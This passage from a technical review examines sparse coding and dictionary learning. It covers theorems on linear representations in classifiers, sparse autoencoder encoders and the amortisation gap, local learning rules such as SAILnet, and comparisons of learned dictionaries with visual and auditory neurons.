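A network trained to do well on average can tolerate rare failures, so the typical case is probably the better guide to what networks can store. The worst case still matters for anyone who fits dictionaries, because a sparse decoder may recover features from x that the network's next layer couldn't read in one step. Recovering a feature therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

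Garg and colleagues also show that the probe for a feature needn't point along the feature's atom. The probe has to be nearly at right angles to the other atoms, and they construct a case where every probe is nearly at right angles to its own atom too. A sparse autoencoder's encoding weights W can therefore differ from its dictionary D without either being wrong.

### Why classifiers might represent features linearly

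None of these results explains why a network with many nonlinear steps should produce activity of the form Dz. The linearity step in the framework of Klindt and colleagues rests on *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024), which assumes that hidden quantities called latent variables, such as an object's position or colour, generate each picture through an unknown nonlinear process. The latent variables form a point on a sphere with many dimensions, and different points always give different pictures. Each class has its own centre on the sphere, and its members cluster around it.

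A network then learns to classify the pictures by minimising cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Reizinger and colleagues prove that if training reaches the lowest possible loss, the activity just before the final linear classifier is a linear function of the latents. The network has then undone the nonlinear process that made the pictures, leaving only a linear mixing of the latents, even though it never received the latents as labels.

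Simulations mostly agree with the theorem, although recovery gets worse as the problem grows. With five latents and 100 classes, a linear map from the network's activity explained 99.8% of the variance in the true latents. With ten latents it explained 97.2%, and with 20 only 82.1%. Very tight clusters reduced it to 65.5% even with five latents. The theorem applies to perfectly trained networks, and these probably fell short of that, as any real network would.

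The networks learned only to name the category of each object in standard sets of computer-generated and simple photographed objects. In one set, a linear readout of a convolutional network's activity correlated 0.99 with an object's size and 0.93 with its viewing angle, compared with 0.21 and 0.04 for a readout of the raw pixels. This is good evidence that learning to name objects can make other properties linearly readable as a side effect. On photographs from ImageNet, linear readouts predicted, better than chance, most of the properties that human annotators had marked. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that those properties are probably not the true latents. Some, such as brightness, could also be read from the pixels or from an untrained network.

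The theorem assumes as many neurons as latents, which is a problem for the common framework. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that researchers began studying superposition because real networks seem to have fewer neurons than features. The theorem also places the latents on a sphere, where typically all of them are nonzero, while compressed sensing needs nearly all of them to be zero. The step that provides linearity and the step that uses sparsity therefore make conflicting assumptions about the latents.

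### More latents than neurons

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, try to join the two steps. They compare the number of neurons, m, with the number of dimensions the task depends on, n′, rather than with the number of latents, n. For example, if a picture has 16 latents but the probabilities of its labels depend only on eight weighted sums of them, then n′ is 8.

Zhou and Klindt prove that if m is at least n′, and training reaches the lowest possible loss, then the part of the activity that affects the classification is linear in the latents. At the lowest loss, the network's predicted probabilities equal the true ones. They assume that the logarithm of the ratio between any two true class probabilities is a weighted sum of the latents. In the network, the same logarithm is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, because the last layer is linear. Each pair of classes therefore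 gives an equation between a weighted sum of activities and a weighted sum of latents. Together, these equations imply this linear relationship.

Much of the linearity therefore comes from the assumption about labels. If a label depends on a shape being both red and square, rather than on each property separately, the theorem applies only if "red and square" counts as its own latent. Any neurons beyond the n′ that the task needs can also respond nonlinearly in ways the classifier ignores, and a dictionary fitted to the raw activity would have to account for those responses too.

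The theorem allows more latents than neurons, as long as m lies between n′ and n. Latents overlap in the activity because the labels depend on them only in certain combinations, and the network represents those combinations. This replaces the usual explanation of superposition, in which the network packs in extra features to make up for a shortage of neurons.

Zhou and Klindt prove that when there are too few neurons, with m smaller than n′, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. A linear encoder with too few neurons responds identically to pictures that differ in ways that matter for their labels, and the proof shows that making the encoder slightly nonlinear in some region always reduces the loss. In their simulations with n′ = 8, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one when both had two, four or six neurons, and the difference disappeared at eight. The result held for three distributions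 of the latents.

This is a problem for the strongest version of the framework. Klindt and colleagues suggested that even the visual cortex has fewer neurons than the world has features. If an animal's tasks depend on all those features separately, the theorem suggests that x = Dz is only an approximation in the cortex, and the guarantees of compressed sensing don't directly apply. The proof assumes that the latents vary freely over a solid region, so it doesn't strictly cover latents with at most k nonzero entries. That probably doesn't help much, because a linear readout of m neurons can't match class scores that vary in more than m dimensions, whether or not the latents are sparse.

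### From mixtures to single latents

Linearity alone leaves the latents mixed together, and Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions under which they can be separated. Under one set, each neuron encodes a single latent. This set requires that the label produces the latents, as when someone thinks of a digit and then draws it. Neither the latents nor the neurons' activities can be negative, and the numbers of neurons, latents and task dimensions must be equal. Among all the networks with the lowest loss, training must arrive at the one with the least total activity for a fixed amount of variation within classes.

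This result depends mainly on the latents being non-negative. If a neuron adds up two non-negative latents, its mean squared activity includes a term for their product, which is always positive. Giving each latent its own neuron removes these terms and so uses the least energy. In simulations with five latents and five neurons, such networks reached nearly one latent per neuron, but slowly. Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, only three of ten runs came close within a million training steps, while all ten did with enough weight decay. When Zhou and Klindt let each latent be negative half the time, the agreement between neurons and latents fell from 0.994 to 0.049, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

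The other set of conditions leads to compressed sensing. Here the label depends on the latents, as when a person labels a photograph. At most k latents are nonzero, and the matrix that maps them to the task's n′ dimensions has a spark greater than 2k. If m is at least n′, the trained network distinguishes two latent vectors exactly when the task does, so its matrix D has the same spark. Every sparse z then produces a different pattern of activity, and sparse inference can recover z if D is known. When D is unknown, as is usual, guaranteeing recovery also requires a result like Hillar and Sommer's theorem.

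Neurons are the code in the first result and the data in the second, which are the two roles they play in the common framework. A single theory that covers both is useful, but the first case requires exactly as many neurons as latents, and it is hard to see why evolution or a network's designer would arrive at that number.

Zhou and Klindt tested the compressed sensing case with eight neurons and 16 latents, of which one to three were active at a time. A linear readout recovered about half of the variance in the latents, as expected with half as many neurons as latents. Sparse inference with the true D recovered nearly all of the variance, whether one, two or three latents were active. Dictionary learning, which estimated D from the activity alone, did worse. Its recovery score, the average correlation between each latent and its best match in the learned code, was about 0.86 with one active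 latent and fell markedly as more became active.

Random atoms in eight dimensions almost always have a spark of 9, which is enough for up to four active latents, so uniqueness wasn't the problem. Since sparse inference worked well when D was known, the search for the dictionary was probably at fault, which is the part that Hillar and Sommer left without a guarantee. The test was also generous, because the encoder was linear by construction and received the latents directly. It therefore checked the recovery step without checking whether a nonlinear network would become linear on its own. (They also looked for signs of shared latents in trained networks and in monkey neurons, where the correlations were weak.)

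### The premise that no theorem supplies

All of these guarantees about sparse recovery assume that the latents are sparse. If a few active features generate each picture or sentence, and some further conditions hold, dictionary learning can find those features. No theorem shows that real pictures and sentences are generated this way. Zhou and Klindt consider this the largest gap in their work, and call it "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle".

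Klindt and colleagues had already called the assumption "somewhat controversial", comparing it to belief in an ideal Platonic reality behind appearances. They offer a weaker reading, in which features are properties that one can extract from a picture, whether or not they produced it. This reading avoids the metaphysics but still requires a definite list of features. It isn't obvious whether an elephant is one feature or a bundle of trunk, tusks and grey skin, and the two lists have different values of n and k. Hillar and Sommer's theorem takes both numbers as fixed in advance, so it gives no basis for choosing between the lists.

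Some properties aren't sparse, whichever list of properties we choose. For example, a picture always has some brightness, and an object in it always has a position and a size. Position and size are among the latents that Reizinger and colleagues recovered best, so some of the clearest evidence that networks represent the world linearly comes from variables that are almost never zero.

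## How a code is computed and a dictionary learned

The theorems on sparse recovery describe which codes and dictionaries fit the data, but not how a system would find them. A brain would have to find them using cells and synapses, whereas a researcher can use any procedure that runs on a computer. The best-known circuit model and the sparse autoencoder compute a code in closely related ways but learn their dictionaries quite differently.

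### Computing a code by competition

In 2008 Rozell, Johnson, Baraniuk and Olshausen published the locally competitive algorithm, a network of model neurons that finds sparse codes for a given dictionary. Each neuron stands for one atom and has an internal state, resembling a cell's voltage, and an output, resembling its firing rate. The input drives each neuron in proportion to how well it matches the neuron's atom, and active neurons inhibit the others in proportion to the overlap between their atoms.

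Write u for the list of internal states and z for the outputs. In the version with non-negative outputs, the network repeats two steps until it settles:

u ← u + η[Dᵀx − u − (DᵀD − I)z]

z = max(0, u − θ)

Here Dᵀx contains the matches between x and the atoms, and the leak term −u makes each state decay. The matrix DᵀD contains the overlaps between atoms. Subtracting the identity matrix I removes each atom's overlap with itself, so no neuron inhibits itself. The step size is η, and the threshold θ is half of the λ in the cost function. When the network settles, every active atom has the same small match, θ, with the part of x that the code does not reconstruct, which is the condition for the lowest cost.

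As an example of this competition, suppose two atoms are 60 degrees apart, so their overlap is 1/2, and the input is exactly the first atom. The matches are 1 and 0.5, so both neurons respond at first. With η = 1 and no threshold, the outputs go from (1, 0.5) to (0.75, 0), (1, 0.125) and (0.94, 0), and settle at (1, 0), where the first neuron accounts for the whole input and inhibits the second to zero.

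In the three-atom example, every overlap is −1/2, so the neurons excite one another instead of inhibiting one another. The point (−1, 0) is d2 + d3, and its sparsest non-negative code is (0, 1, 1). The matches are (−1, 0.5, 0.5), so the first outputs are (0, 0.5, 0.5). Each active neuron then adds half of its output to the other's drive, and their outputs rise through 0.75 and 0.875 towards 1. The neuron for d1 stays silent because its state rises from −1 only as far as 0. These numbers assume a negligible threshold. With λ = 0.2, the penalty on large weights would make the two outputs settle at 0.8.

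Paiton (2019), in *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm*, acknowledges that the algorithm's network lacks much of the anatomy of real brains, but notes that it has lateral connections and recurrent computation. The network also differs from brains in how its neurons communicate. They exchange continuous numbers instead of impulses, and one neuron can excite some neighbours while inhibiting others, which most real neurons don't do. The network is best taken as evidence that a roughly brain-like circuit could do sparse inference.

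### One step, a few steps or many

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

where ReLU means replacing negative numbers with zero. This is just the first step of the competition. If the circuit starts from zero and takes one full step, it outputs max(0, Dᵀx − θ), which is the autoencoder's formula with W = Dᵀ and b = −θ. The autoencoder can learn other values of W and b, but it never gets a second step.

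Gregor and LeCun's learned iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or LISTA (2010), lies between the two. They unrolled an iterative algorithm, writing a fixed number of its steps as the layers of a network. Each layer computes z ← h(Wx + Sz), where h applies a threshold. If W = Dᵀ and S = I − DᵀD, each layer is one full step of the competition. LISTA instead learns W, S and the thresholds from examples, so that a few layers approximate the settled code as closely as possible. A single layer that starts from z = 0 and has non-negative outputs has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's encoder.

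The extra steps matter when several atoms are active. The table shows the outputs for three inputs in the example, with the competition's threshold approaching zero.

| True code | One step, W = Dᵀ, b = 0 | One step, W = Dᵀ, b = 1/2 | Competition, once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2.5, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (2, 0.5, 0) | (1.75, 0, 0) | (2.25, 0, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0) |

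Adding 1/2 to every match corrects the second row, and would do the same for any pair of atoms whose weights are both 1. But it makes the first row wrong, and in the third row both encoders miss the second atom completely.

No other choice of W and b is exact for all pairs. Suppose a list of weights w and a constant b always gave the correct weight for d2. For an input p·d2 + q·d3, the output must equal p for all positive p and q, so b must be 0, w·d2 must be 1 and w·d3 must be 0. The same argument for inputs made from d1 and d2 shows that w·d1 must be 0. But d2 = −d1 − d3, so w·d2 must also be 0, which contradicts w·d2 = 1.

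A slightly deeper encoder avoids the problem. It computes one weighted sum that is zero on d1 and another that is zero on d3, both scaled to equal 1 on d2. The correct weight for d2 is the larger of the two sums, or zero if both are negative, everywhere in the plane. A network with one hidden layer can compute this.

### The amortisation gap

Statisticians call the autoencoder's approach amortised inference, because one learned function, the encoder, replaces a separate search for each data point. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the codes the encoder returns and the best codes available. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

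In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that if two or more features can be active at once, and there are fewer dimensions than features, the standard encoder can't recover every sparse code, even where compressed sensing can. Their argument generalises the one above. By considering features alone and in pairs, they show that the encoder must keep every feature separate from every other, which makes WD a diagonal matrix with n nonzero entries. Such a matrix has rank n, but WD passes through only m dimensions, so its rank is at most m, which is less than n.

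This theorem concerns the worst case, because it requires exact recovery of every possible code. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier results in which an encoder that starts close to the true dictionary finds the right atoms for most random codes. They also note that the theorem does not apply to LISTA and other multistep methods. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much the gap matters in practice.

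Some of their tests used artificial data with 16 features, three of them active at a time, compressed into eight dimensions. They scored the codes by the same average correlation that Zhou and Klindt used. When the encoders were trained on the true codes, one with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When the methods had the true dictionary but not the true codes, the encoder with the hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising the code separately for each data point scored highest.

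The ranking changed in the usual situation, where neither the codes nor the dictionary is available. The two encoders recovered codes almost equally well, while ordinary sparse coding did more than 10% better. The test's design may explain part of that difference. The true weights followed a normal distribution, so about half were negative, and an encoder that ends with a ReLU can't output negative numbers. The comparison between the two encoders is fairer, since both would have this limitation.

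O'Neill and colleagues also fitted dictionaries of 16,896 atoms to one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose activation vectors have 768 entries. They asked the language model GPT-4o to explain 500 learned features from each method, then tested whether a second copy could use the explanations to predict which passages would activate the features. The median F1 score was 0.83 for the encoder with a hidden layer and about 0.6 for both the standard sparse autoencoder and the locally competitive algorithm.

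That last result counts against the idea that better inference makes features more readable, because the locally competitive algorithm took 100 inference steps for each batch of data with no gain in readability. O'Neill and colleagues suspect they trained it poorly. This is plausible, since it had the largest reconstruction error of the three methods, although it also used the fewest atoms per input. They say the hidden layer's success also needs further investigation. The experiment is good evidence that a more complex encoder needn't produce unreadable features, but only weak evidence that closing the amortisation gap makes features easier to read.

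Another consideration favors a simple encoder. Bricken and colleagues worried in 2023 that a more powerful method might extract features that the transformer itself doesn't use. The third row of the table shows how this could happen, since a neuron in the next layer whose weights point along d2 would also output zero for 2·d1 + 0.5·d2. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the second feature is linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

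O'Neill and colleagues reply that a simple encoder is too restrictive because the activations come from many rounds of complex computation. This addresses how the activations arise, but the worry is about what happens to them next. A better reply would be that later layers can combine several neurons and so carry out something like the deeper encoder's calculation. Whether they do so for a particular feature has to be tested, and an interpretability score can't settle it, since a feature can be easy to explain without affecting the network's output.

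For very large dictionaries, the amount of computation is another reason to keep the single step. Each step of the competition compares the reconstruction with the input and then matches the difference against every atom, so 100 steps take roughly 200 times the arithmetic of the autoencoder's encoder. Klindt and colleagues list sparse inference for tens of millions of features as an open problem, and suggest that poor inference may be one reason dictionaries fitted to different models don't always agree.

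### What an encoder assumes about the features

The form of the encoder also affects which features an autoencoder can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes each common encoder as a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear operation. This operation is usually a projection, which moves the result to the nearest point in a permitted set. A ReLU encoder permits any list of non-negative numbers, while a TopK encoder permits only those with at most k nonzero entries. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

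A ReLU or JumpReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can detect a feature only if such a boundary separates the inputs that have the feature from those that don't. In the example, the atom d2 belongs in the code of every point less than 120 degrees from it on either side, which is two-thirds of the plane. No straight line has two-thirds of the directions on one side, so a single ReLU unit can't detect whether d2 is present, let alone return its weight.

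In a TopK encoder, as in the locally competitive algorithm, whether a unit is active depends on the other units. In the example, when two atoms are active, the absent atom always has the lowest match, so an encoder with k = 2 ranks the right two highest. The constant b must be large enough to keep both values positive, and the weights will usually still be wrong. The same constant can make the encoder activate a second unit when only one atom is active.

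Hindupur and colleagues describe this last fault of TopK more generally as an assumption that every concept needs the same number of units. They cite evidence that this assumption is false for language models. The days of the week lie on a circle, which takes up two dimensions, while other concepts, such as truth, seem to need only one. ReLU and JumpReLU can use different numbers of units for different concepts, but they require flat boundaries. They designed an encoder called SpaDE to address both problems. In tests ranging from artificial data to the activations of real models, SpaDE found concepts that the other encoders missed.

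They conclude that encoders aren't interchangeable and that none will be best for all data. This matters for anyone who uses sparse autoencoders to compare brains with artificial networks. An encoder applied to both may suit one system's activity much better than the other's, so a difference between the two dictionaries could come from the encoder.

### When training settles on the wrong dictionary

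Training may find the wrong atoms even with a suitable encoder. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies where training can get stuck. In one example, there are two features at right angles and two units, only one of which may be active at a time. The first unit responds equally to both features, and the second never responds. The first unit's atom then points halfway between the features, and the reconstruction of each is half right. No other atom gives a smaller error if the encoder is fixed, and no small change to the encoder reduces the error if the atoms are fixed.

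Tang and colleagues call such a point a spurious partial minimum. They show that if an encoder can divide the features among the units so that some unit responds to two or more, then that division has a spurious partial minimum. These minima are therefore very common, but it is sometimes possible to leave one without increasing the error. In the two-feature example, the first unit could gradually stop responding to one of the features, with its atom turning to match, while the total error stayed the same. The second unit could then start responding to that feature. Gradient descent may still get stuck, because it moves in directions that reduce the error, and the error is constant along this path.

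When units never respond, researchers often resample them, giving them new weights during training. Tang and colleagues tried this on an autoencoder with 131,072 units for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and training reached a lower final loss.

Tang and colleagues show that an autoencoder with more units than there are features can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering a single true feature. The loss they analyse counts only inputs with one active feature. Their result is consistent with Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem, which requires the data to contain many combinations of features and the learned dictionary to have exactly as many atoms as the true one. But researchers fitting a dictionary to a real network don't know the true number of features, and usually choose a large dictionary to be safe.

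Their benchmark also shows how much the encoder matters. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each present 1% of the time, and every autoencoder had 16,000 units. A TopK autoencoder recovered 84.9% of the features with a match of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered none, and their average best matches were 0.205 and 0.237, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions.

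The training settings probably explain part of why these results are so close to chance. The measure may also be unfair, because Tang and colleagues compared the true atoms with the encoder's weights, and Garg and colleagues' work implies that good encoding weights need not point in the same directions as the atoms. Tang and colleagues raised recovery slightly, to 87.6% for TopK, by tying some units to features they already knew. Such features are rarely known for a language model, and even more rarely for a brain.

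### Local learning rules

Once a system has a code, it can improve its dictionary by moving each atom in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error:

change in dᵢ = η·zᵢ·(x − Dz)

The residual, x − Dz, is the part of the input that the code does not reproduce. Olshausen and Field's 1996 method and the decoder of a sparse autoencoder both use this rule.

The rule is hard to implement in a brain. Each entry of dᵢ would be the strength of a synapse between one input fibre and neuron i, but the residual also depends on the activity of all the other neurons and the strengths of their synapses. The information available at a real synapse is probably limited to the activity of the two cells it connects and its own current strength. Neuroscientists call a rule local if it needs only this information. Extra cells that computed the residual would make the error-reducing rule local, but the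 model would then have to assume they exist.

Peter Földiák proposed a fully local alternative in 1990 that combines three rules. A Hebbian rule strengthens the connection from an input to a neuron when both are active. An anti-Hebbian rule strengthens the inhibition between two neurons that are active together too often. The third rule raises a neuron's threshold if it has been too active and lowers it if it has been too quiet.

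SAILnet, which Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese introduced in 2011, applies similar rules to model neurons that fire impulses. If p is the target rate of firing, zᵢ is the number of impulses from neuron i, and dᵢ is now the list of its input weights, the changes are proportional to:

- zᵢzⱼ − p² for the inhibition between neurons i and j
- zᵢ(x − zᵢdᵢ) for the input weights of neuron i
- zᵢ − p for the threshold of neuron i

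The rule for the input weights is nearly the same as the error-reducing rule, but it subtracts only the neuron's own contribution, zᵢdᵢ, instead of the contributions of all the neurons, Dz.

The three atoms show when this shortcut is safe. Suppose the neurons have already learned the right atoms, and d2 and d3 are both active with weight 1. The residual is zero, so the error-reducing rule changes nothing. The local rule wrongly changes the second neuron's weights in the direction x − d2 = d3. When d2 is active with d1, the local rule moves those weights towards d1.

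If the two pairs are equally common, the errors add up to d1 + d3 = −d2, which shortens the weights without changing their direction. But if d2 appears with d3 more often than with d1, the weights will drift towards d3. Anti-Hebbian inhibition works against this by discouraging neurons from being active together too often. Local rules should therefore work well when features occur independently, and less well when some tend to occur together.

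Backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks, isn't local. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards to compute how much each weight contributed to it. In a sparse autoencoder, leaving the sparsity penalty aside, the change to an active unit's encoding weights is proportional to x multiplied by dᵢ·(x − Dz). Computing this change requires the unit's decoding weights, which are elsewhere in the network, and the error in every entry of the output. In a deep network, the calculation has to go back through every layer. Neuroscientists have long doubted that brains can run backpropagation in this form, because synapses carry signals in only one direction.

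Another practical difference is what happens to units that never respond. Backpropagation leaves them unchanged, because changing their weights slightly has no effect on the output. In SAILnet, a silent neuron's threshold falls until it starts firing. Resampling can also revive silent units in sparse autoencoders, but researchers have to add it to the training procedure.

### What a shared objective implies

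In *On the Sparse Structure of Natural Sounds and Natural Images*, Dodds and DeWeese (2019) tested whether the learning rule affects what a system learns. They trained SAILnet and a conventional method on photographs and recordings of speech. The conventional method computed codes with the locally competitive algorithm and learned its dictionary with the error-reducing rule. To make the data comparable, they turned the speech into spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time, and reduced each spectrogram segment and image patch from 6,400 numbers to 200.

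The two methods learned qualitatively the same features from photographs, including the edge-like patterns familiar from simple cells, but different features from speech. Dodds and DeWeese also found that the features of photographs are all about equally sparse, whereas those of speech vary widely in sparseness. Some speech features, such as sharp onsets, also have lopsided distributions, because speech often starts suddenly but usually fades gradually. SAILnet pushes every neuron towards the same firing rate, which probably suits photographs better than speech.

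When two systems learn similar features, that is weak evidence that they learn in the same way. Dodds and DeWeese got much the same results from their conventional method, Olshausen and Field's original algorithm and, where the comparison made sense, independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent components. When the structure in the data is strong and regular, many algorithms will find it. A match between learned atoms and the receptive fields of real neurons supports the idea that the brain's code is sparse, but it can't show how the brain learned that code.

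A shared objective also does not reliably lead two systems to the same dictionary. Hillar and Sommer's theorem guarantees matching atoms only if the fit is perfect. Real systems stop before reaching a perfect fit, and where they stop depends on the encoder, the learning rule and the starting point.

It isn't clear that language models share an objective with brains. A brain could benefit from a sparse code. When single neurons stand for single items, for example, Hebbian learning can link an item to any output in one trial, according to the Scholarpedia article *Sparse coding*. A language model learns mainly by predicting text, and nothing in that objective directly rewards a sparse code. The sparse objective belongs to the researchers' autoencoder, so its close relationship to the circuit models can't show that brains and language models learn in the same way.

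Data for which the algorithms predict different features would better test how brains learn. For example, SAILnet and conventional sparse coding predict different features for speech, and recordings from the auditory system could show which set is closer to the brain's.

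## Simulations that predict how sensory neurons respond

Comparing learned atoms with real neurons can test whether sensory neurons respond to the features that a sparse code would use, even when it can't identify the brain's learning rule. Olshausen and Field's 1996 comparison made sparse coding a theory of the brain.

### Photographs and simple cells

The receptive field of a simple cell is localized (it covers a small part of the visual field), oriented (the cell responds best to edges at a particular angle), and bandpass (the cell responds best to detail of a certain coarseness). Olshausen and Field knew of several earlier attempts to train networks on natural images, but none had produced a full set of receptive fields with all three properties. Principal components, for example, spread across the whole image patch.

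Before training, they filtered their photographs. Gradual changes in brightness account for most of the variance in a natural image, so a method that minimises squared error would concentrate on them and neglect fine edges. The filter gave coarse and fine detail roughly equal variance, a step called whitening. It also removed the finest detail, where the square pixel grid causes artefacts.

They checked the method on artificial images with known components. Each image consisted of a few bright pixels, a few gratings, or a few overlapping Gabor patterns, which are short sets of stripes that fade out at the edges. Starting from random atoms, the method recovered the right components every time.

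On the photographs, the vast majority of the 192 atoms became localized, oriented and bandpass, like the receptive fields of simple cells. The average atom was 1.3 times as long as it was wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells. It responded to stripe widths spanning 1.1 octaves (an octave is a factor of two), compared with about 1.5 for the cells. A unit's response also depends on competition with other units, so Olshausen and Field mapped each unit's receptive field with single spots, much as a physiologist might. The maps closely resembled the atoms.

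Training also made the code sparser. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, was 7 with random atoms and 20 with the learned ones. Three different sparsity penalties gave similar atoms. Olshausen and Field concluded that the goals of preserving information and keeping the code sparse were enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. They did not explain other properties, such as the preference of some cells for one direction of motion.

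In their 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field also predicted that a unit's output in an overcomplete dictionary would not be just a weighted sum of the pixels. When atoms overlap, competition can silence a unit even though its atom partly matches the input. Real simple cells also deviate slightly from weighted sums, and Olshausen and Field suggested that a sparse, overcomplete code might be the reason.

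A stimulus outside a simple cell's receptive field can change the cell's response to a stimulus inside it. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) showed that a single sparse coding model reproduces a wide variety of these effects. This is evidence about how the code is computed, whereas the 1996 comparison was mainly about the shapes of the atoms.

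### Variety among real cells

The receptive fields of real simple cells vary more in shape than the 1996 atoms do. Some are compact and roughly round, while others are long with several stripes. In 2007 Rehn and Sommer reproduced this variety with a model that limits the number of active neurons instead of penalising their total activity. SAILnet later reproduced it using only local learning rules. As of 2019, Dodds and DeWeese knew of no other algorithm that learned the full range of shapes using both local rules and impulse-firing neurons.

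Whether a dictionary helps to predict how individual neurons respond is a stricter test than resemblance in shape. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) applied this test in *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors improve receptive field characterization*, using recordings from the primary visual cortex of two macaques. One monkey had viewed 9,500 black-and-white patterns, including bars, curves, corners and crosses, and the other had viewed half of them.

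Wu and colleagues fitted an encoding model to each of 781 neurons in the first monkey and 632 in the second. An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain responses from features of the stimulus. Theirs slides a set of small patterns across the image, measures how well each pattern matches at each position, and predicts the neuron's response from a weighted sum of the results. In the main version, the patterns were 24 atoms from a sparse dictionary trained on natural images. The fitting adjusted only the weights.

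The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual responses for the first monkey, using patterns that played no part in the fitting.

| Small patterns in the model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 24 atoms from a sparse dictionary | 0.453 |
| Gabor patterns | 0.377 |
| Gabor patterns and three round, centre-surround patterns | 0.395 |
| 4 patterns learned from the neuron's own responses | 0.414 |
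| 9 patterns learned from the neuron's own responses | 0.448 |

Wu and colleagues trained the sparse dictionary without any neural data, yet it did as well as the model with nine patterns fitted to each neuron, which had about twice as many parameters to fit. The dictionary also needed less data, as its performance fell by 18% with a quarter of the training data, compared with 25% for the nine-pattern model. Its advantage over Gabor patterns was largest for neurons that prefer complex shapes such as corners, with a correlation of 0.408 for the dictionary and 0.319 for the Gabor patterns. For neurons tuned to simple orientations, the correlations were 0.424 for the dictionary and 0.389 for the Gabor patterns.

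Wu and colleagues point out that their test patterns strongly resemble the atoms of the dictionary, which may have favoured the dictionary. When they fitted the models to one monkey's responses to natural images, the difference in performance between sparse and Gabor patterns no longer separated the two groups of neurons. They had relatively few such responses, so the method may have had too little data. But the preference for corners and crosses could also be partly due to the stimuli.

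The model also differs from Olshausen and Field's theory, in which each neuron corresponds to one atom. In this model, a neuron's predicted response can depend on all 24 atoms, and the atoms don't compete. The result supports the dictionary as a description of what these neurons respond to, but it doesn't test whether the neurons use a sparse code.

### Speech and the auditory midbrain

If sparse coding is a general principle of sensory systems, it should also work for sound. In *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus*, Carlson, Ming and DeWeese (2012) trained dictionaries on recordings of people telling stories in about 30 languages. Each data point was a spectrogram of 216 milliseconds of speech, reduced to 200 numbers, and the dictionaries had 100 to 800 atoms. Like a spectrogram, an auditory receptive field is a pattern over frequency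 and time, in which some regions excite the neuron and others suppress it.

Some atoms were harmonic stacks, the evenly spaced frequencies of a voiced sound. Others responded to sudden onsets or to formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. In the smallest dictionary, the most heavily used atoms were small checkerboards of excitation and suppression. Carlson and colleagues found similar checkerboards, with roughly four to nine regions, among published receptive fields of gerbil and cat neurons in the inferior colliculus, a midbrain relay between the ear and the cortex. To their knowledge, no earlier theory had predicted these patterns.

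Neurons in the inferior colliculus that resolve fine differences in frequency tend to have poor resolution in time, and vice versa. The atoms of the largest spectrogram dictionary showed the same trade-off.

The evidence is weaker than for vision because Carlson and colleagues matched atoms to neurons by eye and didn't measure how many neurons have a good match. They also drew the neurons from several species and from the midbrain, thalamus and cortex, so some matches were likely. Harmonic stacks look like receptive fields from an earlier relay, but nobody had reported them in the impulses of inferior colliculus neurons. Carlson and colleagues reply that they didn't fit the model to any neural data and had only about eight versions of it to choose from.

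But replacing the spectrogram with a more realistic model of the inner ear made the atoms smoother and simpler, and they matched the neurons less well. The dictionary that lacked the trade-off in resolution used this ear model, but it also had only an eighth as many atoms as the one that showed the trade-off, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the ear model and how much from the size of the dictionary.

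The checkerboards also account for part of the difference Dodds and DeWeese found between SAILnet and conventional sparse coding on speech. With 2,000 atoms, ten times the number of dimensions in the data, the conventional method learned checkerboards and SAILnet didn't, and this held across different random starting points for training. A checkerboard's positive and negative responses to speech are about equally common and only moderately sparse, whereas nearly all of SAILnet's atoms had lopsided responses.

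The algorithm with the more realistic learning rules is thus worse at predicting the receptive fields of the most distinctive neurons in the auditory midbrain. Only some sparse coding algorithms predict these receptive fields. This doesn't refute sparse coding, since the brain might learn by some other local rule, or evolution might have shaped the inferior colliculus directly.

### Animals reared with abnormal vision

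All of these studies compare a trained model with the neurons of animals that had normal experience. The model could match these neurons even if experience did little to shape them, because evolution could have built in receptive fields suited to natural scenes. Some structure is present before an animal opens its eyes. A better test is to change what a young animal sees and check whether its neurons change as the theory predicts.

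*Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) applied this test to decades of experiments on cats. Simple cells are the first cells in the visual pathway that combine input from both eyes, and many of the experiments disrupted this combination by preventing one eye from seeing or by showing the two eyes different things.

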